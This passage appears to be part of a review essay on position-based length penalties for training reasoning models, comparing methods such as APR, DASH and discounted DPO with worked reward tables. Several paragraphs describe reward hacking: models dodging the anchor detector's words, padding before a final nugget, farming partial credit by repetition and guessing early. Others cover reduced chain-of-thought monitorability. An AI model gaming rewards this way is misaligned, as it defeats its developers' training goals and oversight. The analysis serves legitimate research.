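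The researchers trained the same two base models and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. The 1.5B model's outputs became 53% shorter, and its average accuracy rose from 44.7% to 52.0%. The 7B model's outputs became 57% shorter, and its accuracy rose from 55.2% to 61.6%.

Much of APR's gain in accuracy probably comes from finishing within the token limit. The test stopped every output at 8,192 tokens, and the original 1.5B model hit that limit in 351 of 480 attempts at AIME 2024. It got 19.2% right, and APR raised that to 29.0%. But when Zhen and colleagues allowed about twice as many tokens, the original model got 28.5% with no extra training.

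It is also unclear how much of the shortening comes from penalising the tail. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that training with a short token limit may itself bias a model towards short outputs. Chang, Zhu and colleagues used a training algorithm called DAPO, which has its own penalty for overlong outputs. With β at 0.0005, GRPO took 600 steps to make outputs as short as DAPO made them in 50. DLER, which limits total length regardless of where the answer falls, scored about three points higher than APR at both model sizes, with outputs only about 60 tokens longer.

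APR left less text after the answer than DLER did, 14% of the 1.5B model's trace compared with 23%. But the researchers measured this with the same rule that located the anchor in training, which looks for words that signal a conclusion or a check. If a model learned to avoid those words, its text after the answer would be neither penalised nor counted. The total length fell too much for that to be the whole explanation, but measuring with a different method of locating the answer would be a better test.

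GRPO can also make the size of the penalty irrelevant. If every attempt at a problem is correct, the rewards differ only because of tail length, and GRPO rescales those differences. Two correct attempts with tails of 100 and 300 tokens get training signals of +1 and −1 whatever β is. DAPO skips problems where every attempt is correct, so the penalty has no direct effect on them, although cutting is probably safest there.

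### Waiting until the model is right

A length penalty on wrong answers rewards a short wrong answer more than a long one, so a model can gain by giving up on a hard problem. A lazy length penalty applies only when the model's answer is correct. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes one example, Short-RL, which Yuan and colleagues (2025) found could make training more stable. Why such rewards resist collapse was still an open question.

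A lazy penalty limits when the penalty applies but not where, so within a correct trace it can penalise every token equally, including the working. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a bonus of this kind on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The shortest correct attempt earned an extra 0.2, and a correct attempt twice as long earned 0.1. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 58.5% with the bonus and 61.8% for the same training without it, and the model trained with the bonus recovered less often from wrong intermediate answers. On AIME 2025, accuracy was half a percentage point higher with the bonus, so the harm wasn't consistent.

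Training can also penalise a kind of text wherever it appears. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a production model whose developers reduced the reward for correct responses that contained words such as "wait" and "hmm", which suggest that reasoning has leaked into the response. The average number of these words per response fell from 7.3 to 0.6. The developers exempted mathematics and reasoning tasks in the model's thinking mode, where those words may introduce a useful correction.

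### Does the penalty leave room for checking?

When a model finishes a calculation, it has no confirmation that its answer is right. A check that confirms the answer lowers the reward because it adds text after the first correct answer, but a check that finds a mistake incurs no penalty because it comes before that point.

Suppose a model takes 800 tokens to reach an answer that is right 90% of the time, and can then spend 200 tokens checking it. These are the average rewards, ignoring Zhen and colleagues' repetition factor and assuming that the model stops once the check is done:

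| Reward | No check | Check that corrects half the mistakes | Check that corrects every mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Tail as a share of the trace | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| APR, β = 0.0002 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| APR, β = 0.0005 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

When the tail is measured as a share, the model does best by skipping even a perfect check that would raise its accuracy from 90% to 100%. Either check is worthwhile under APR's lower penalty, but only the perfect one is worthwhile under its higher penalty.

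In mathematics, checking after the first answer is usually much less effective than this. Chang, Zhu and colleagues found that the 1.5B model's first answer on MATH500 matched its final one 95.8% of the time, which helps explain why Zhen and colleagues could remove the text after the first answer with so little loss of accuracy. The trained model may also have learned to check its work before writing an answer. The same penalty could reduce accuracy more in code or medicine, where a late check might find more mistakes.

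Lee and colleagues propose a gentler method, DASH. It divides a trace at each answer the model writes and gives each stretch its own training signal, which is positive if the stretch ends in a correct answer and negative if it ends in a wrong one. The positive signal shrinks each time the model repeats a correct answer, but it never reaches zero. If it halved each time, three statements of the right answer in a row would get signals of 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

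Across four sets of mathematics problems, adding DASH raised the Nemotron model's average accuracy from 57.0% to 57.5% with GRPO and from 58.1% to 59.5% with a variant called DR-GRPO. These gains are small, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 2.8 points with DR-GRPO. Correct traces with DASH contained an average of 0.92 contradictions that the model later resolved, compared with 0.47 for GRPO. Lee and colleagues describe the reasoning as longer but more productive, so DASH is better suited to improving late text than to saving tokens.

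### Is a shorter trace harder to follow?

People who oversee a model may want to read its trace to find out why it gave an answer. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three models to reason briefly, using a fixed token limit, a target length in the prompt or a bonus for being shorter than other attempts. Other language models then predicted each model's answer to a related question, with and without its trace:

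gain = (accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the trace and 80% with it, the gain is a third, because errors fall from 30% to 20%. Training lowered the gain significantly in 11 of 15 settings. For Olmo3-7B, a target length made traces about 70% shorter and cut the gain from 38% to about 21%. But for Qwen3-8B, the bonus for traces shorter than the others cut their length by 65% and raised the gain from 30% to 33%.

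Missing text explains only part of the loss. The trained models also answered less consistently, which makes them harder to predict from any trace. One task was to predict diabetes from patient records. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the rest. After training with one target length, it answered yes 91% of the time for diabetic levels and about a quarter of the time for normal ones, although it still named glucose as the main risk factor in its traces.

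Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could tell from the trace that a user's opinion or a misleading cue had changed the answer. It mostly still could after the training, except under very heavy compression. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a LessWrong post, reports that faithfulness rose with a length penalty in a test that planted hints in questions. That test resembles the monitoring test more than the prediction test, so the results needn't conflict.

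None of these three training methods targets the tail, and the readers were language models, so the results don't settle whether people would find a trace harder to follow if it ended at the answer. A final check can show a reader which fact the answer depends on, even when it doesn't change the answer.

### Giving late tokens less weight

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, apply position to preference training on ordinary responses. DPO scores a response by the sum of its tokens' gains in log probability since the start of training. Shao and colleagues multiply each gain by a weight that shrinks along the text:

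score = β × sum of γ^t × gain of token t

With γ at 0.99, the weight is about 0.37 at token 100 and 0.05 at token 300. The researchers tried values from 0.95 to 0.99 and recommend 0.98, which gives 0.13 and 0.002. By default they start counting at the beginning of the prompt, which lowers every weight in a response by the same factor. For the 300-token chicken response, the weight is divided like this:

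| Part | Share of tokens | Share of weight, γ = 0.99 | Share of weight, γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesies | 7% | 19% | 33% |
| Core answer | 20% | 39% | 47% |
| Supporting detail | 40% | 33% | 18% |
| Recap | 33% | 9% | 2% |

The recap almost disappears from training, but the courtesies get a third of the weight because they come first.

Decay gives late text less weight, which weakens whatever the model learns about it from the preference pairs but doesn't penalise it. The model learns less strongly to write or omit recaps, depending on whether raters like them, whereas a penalty would discourage recaps in either case. The marker that ends a response is also a late token, so the model gets little training on whether to stop at token 200 or token 300.

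The effect on length was mixed, as we would expect. The table compares γ = 0.98 with ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval, using the better of two DPO settings where the models wrote their own training pairs. Lengths are in characters.

| Training pairs | Model | Length, DPO → decay | Length-controlled win rate, DPO → decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | Llama3-8B | 1,937 → 1,705 | 49.9% → 53.5% |
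| Written by the model | Gemma2-9B | 1,948 → 1,950 | 57.1% → 59.7% |
| Written by the model | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 2,160 → 1,853 | 57.3% → 62.1% |
| From a public dataset | Llama3-8B | 1,880 → 1,954 | 40.3% → 44.1% |
| From a public dataset | Gemma2-9B | 1,546 → 1,746 | 48.8% → 51.0% |
| From a public dataset | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 1,821 → 1,778 | 49.3% → 55.4% |

Win rates rose in every row, so the method may well improve responses, but it doesn't reliably shorten them. With the public dataset, the steepest decay, γ = 0.95, produced longer responses than either DPO or the starting model for all three models. In one example from Shao and colleagues, a user asks for the largest ocean in the world. The DPO model gives no explanation, while the decay model adds a detailed one. The researchers count this as an improvement, though a reader who only wanted the name might disagree.

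Giving later tokens more weight did worse than ordinary DPO. This is weak evidence that late text matters less, because when γ is 1.01, token 300 gets about 20 times the weight of the first token.

### Where does an explanation end?

Zhen and colleagues accept that their method would need a different boundary for open-ended tasks, such as an essay, a plan or medical advice. They found that it shortened traces on science questions and code, but those also have checkable answers. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reports that an ordinary length penalty worked well on a yes-or-no question about stories. Its authors expected the balance to be harder to strike in long-form writing, where they did not test the penalty.

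A developer could put the boundary at the end of a minimal answer. In the chicken response that is token 80, so a tail penalty based on share would leave 27% of the reward and train the model to drop the supporting detail along with the recap. The slow cook would then lose the holding time. With the boundary at token 200, the response keeps 67% of the reward, and cutting the recap restores the full reward. The penalty misses the courtesies in both cases because they come before the answer.

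With nuggets, an answer can have several necessary points, and the boundary can be the end of the last one. But a model could then save a nugget for its final sentence, after any amount of padding, and have no tail. This loophole is like stretching the text before a mathematical answer. Scoring each nugget by its position, as the S-measure does, would discourage the delay. Models may also repeat nuggets if the evaluator credits them more than once. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) warns that models often "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps, and describes a deduction of 0.3 for going in circles without reaching the answer. Crediting only the first mention would be simpler than a deduction.

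People could mark where each response should have stopped, but they would disagree, and collecting marks for thousands of new responses during training would be expensive. Training a second model to imitate the marks would be cheaper, but the language model could learn to write openings that the second model wrongly marks as complete. GPT-4o agreed poorly with Poddar and colleagues' annotators, so an AI judge can't replace human annotators without testing.

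### Rewarding an early guess

A reward for early answers can favour guessing. Suppose a model can guess within 50 characters and be right 60% of the time, or work the answer out first, finish at character 250 and be right 90% of the time. It can also guess and then work the answer out by character 300. Under the S-measure's discount with L = 500, a correct answer at character 50 earns 450 points and one at character 250 earns 250. The average scores are:

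| Strategy | Wrong answers cost nothing | Wrong answers lose what a right one would earn |
|---|---|---|
| Guess only | 270 | 90 |
| Guess, then work it out | 330 | 130 |
| Work it out first | 225 | 200 |

If mistakes aren't penalised, the best strategy is to guess and then correct the guess if necessary, even though four readers in ten would see a wrong answer first. The model might also defend its guess instead of correcting it. Penalising mistakes makes it better to work out the answer first. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) deals with a similar problem across repeated attempts. It gives a correct answer at attempt t a reward of γ^t and discourages blind guessing with a separate penalty for repeated answers.

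Applying the position reward only to the response, and not to the reasoning trace, would remove much of the conflict. Caveats would still be at risk. For example, a drug interaction warning usually comes after the dose, so a tail penalty would train the model to omit it, and an early-answer reward would give it little credit.

None of these studies measured how often a position-based penalty removes a needed caveat. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on responses from at least two different models after training or selection, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. A developer testing a position-based penalty should also include prompts for which experts have listed the necessary warnings, then count how many of those warnings remain in the responses and how many of the model's first statements are wrong.
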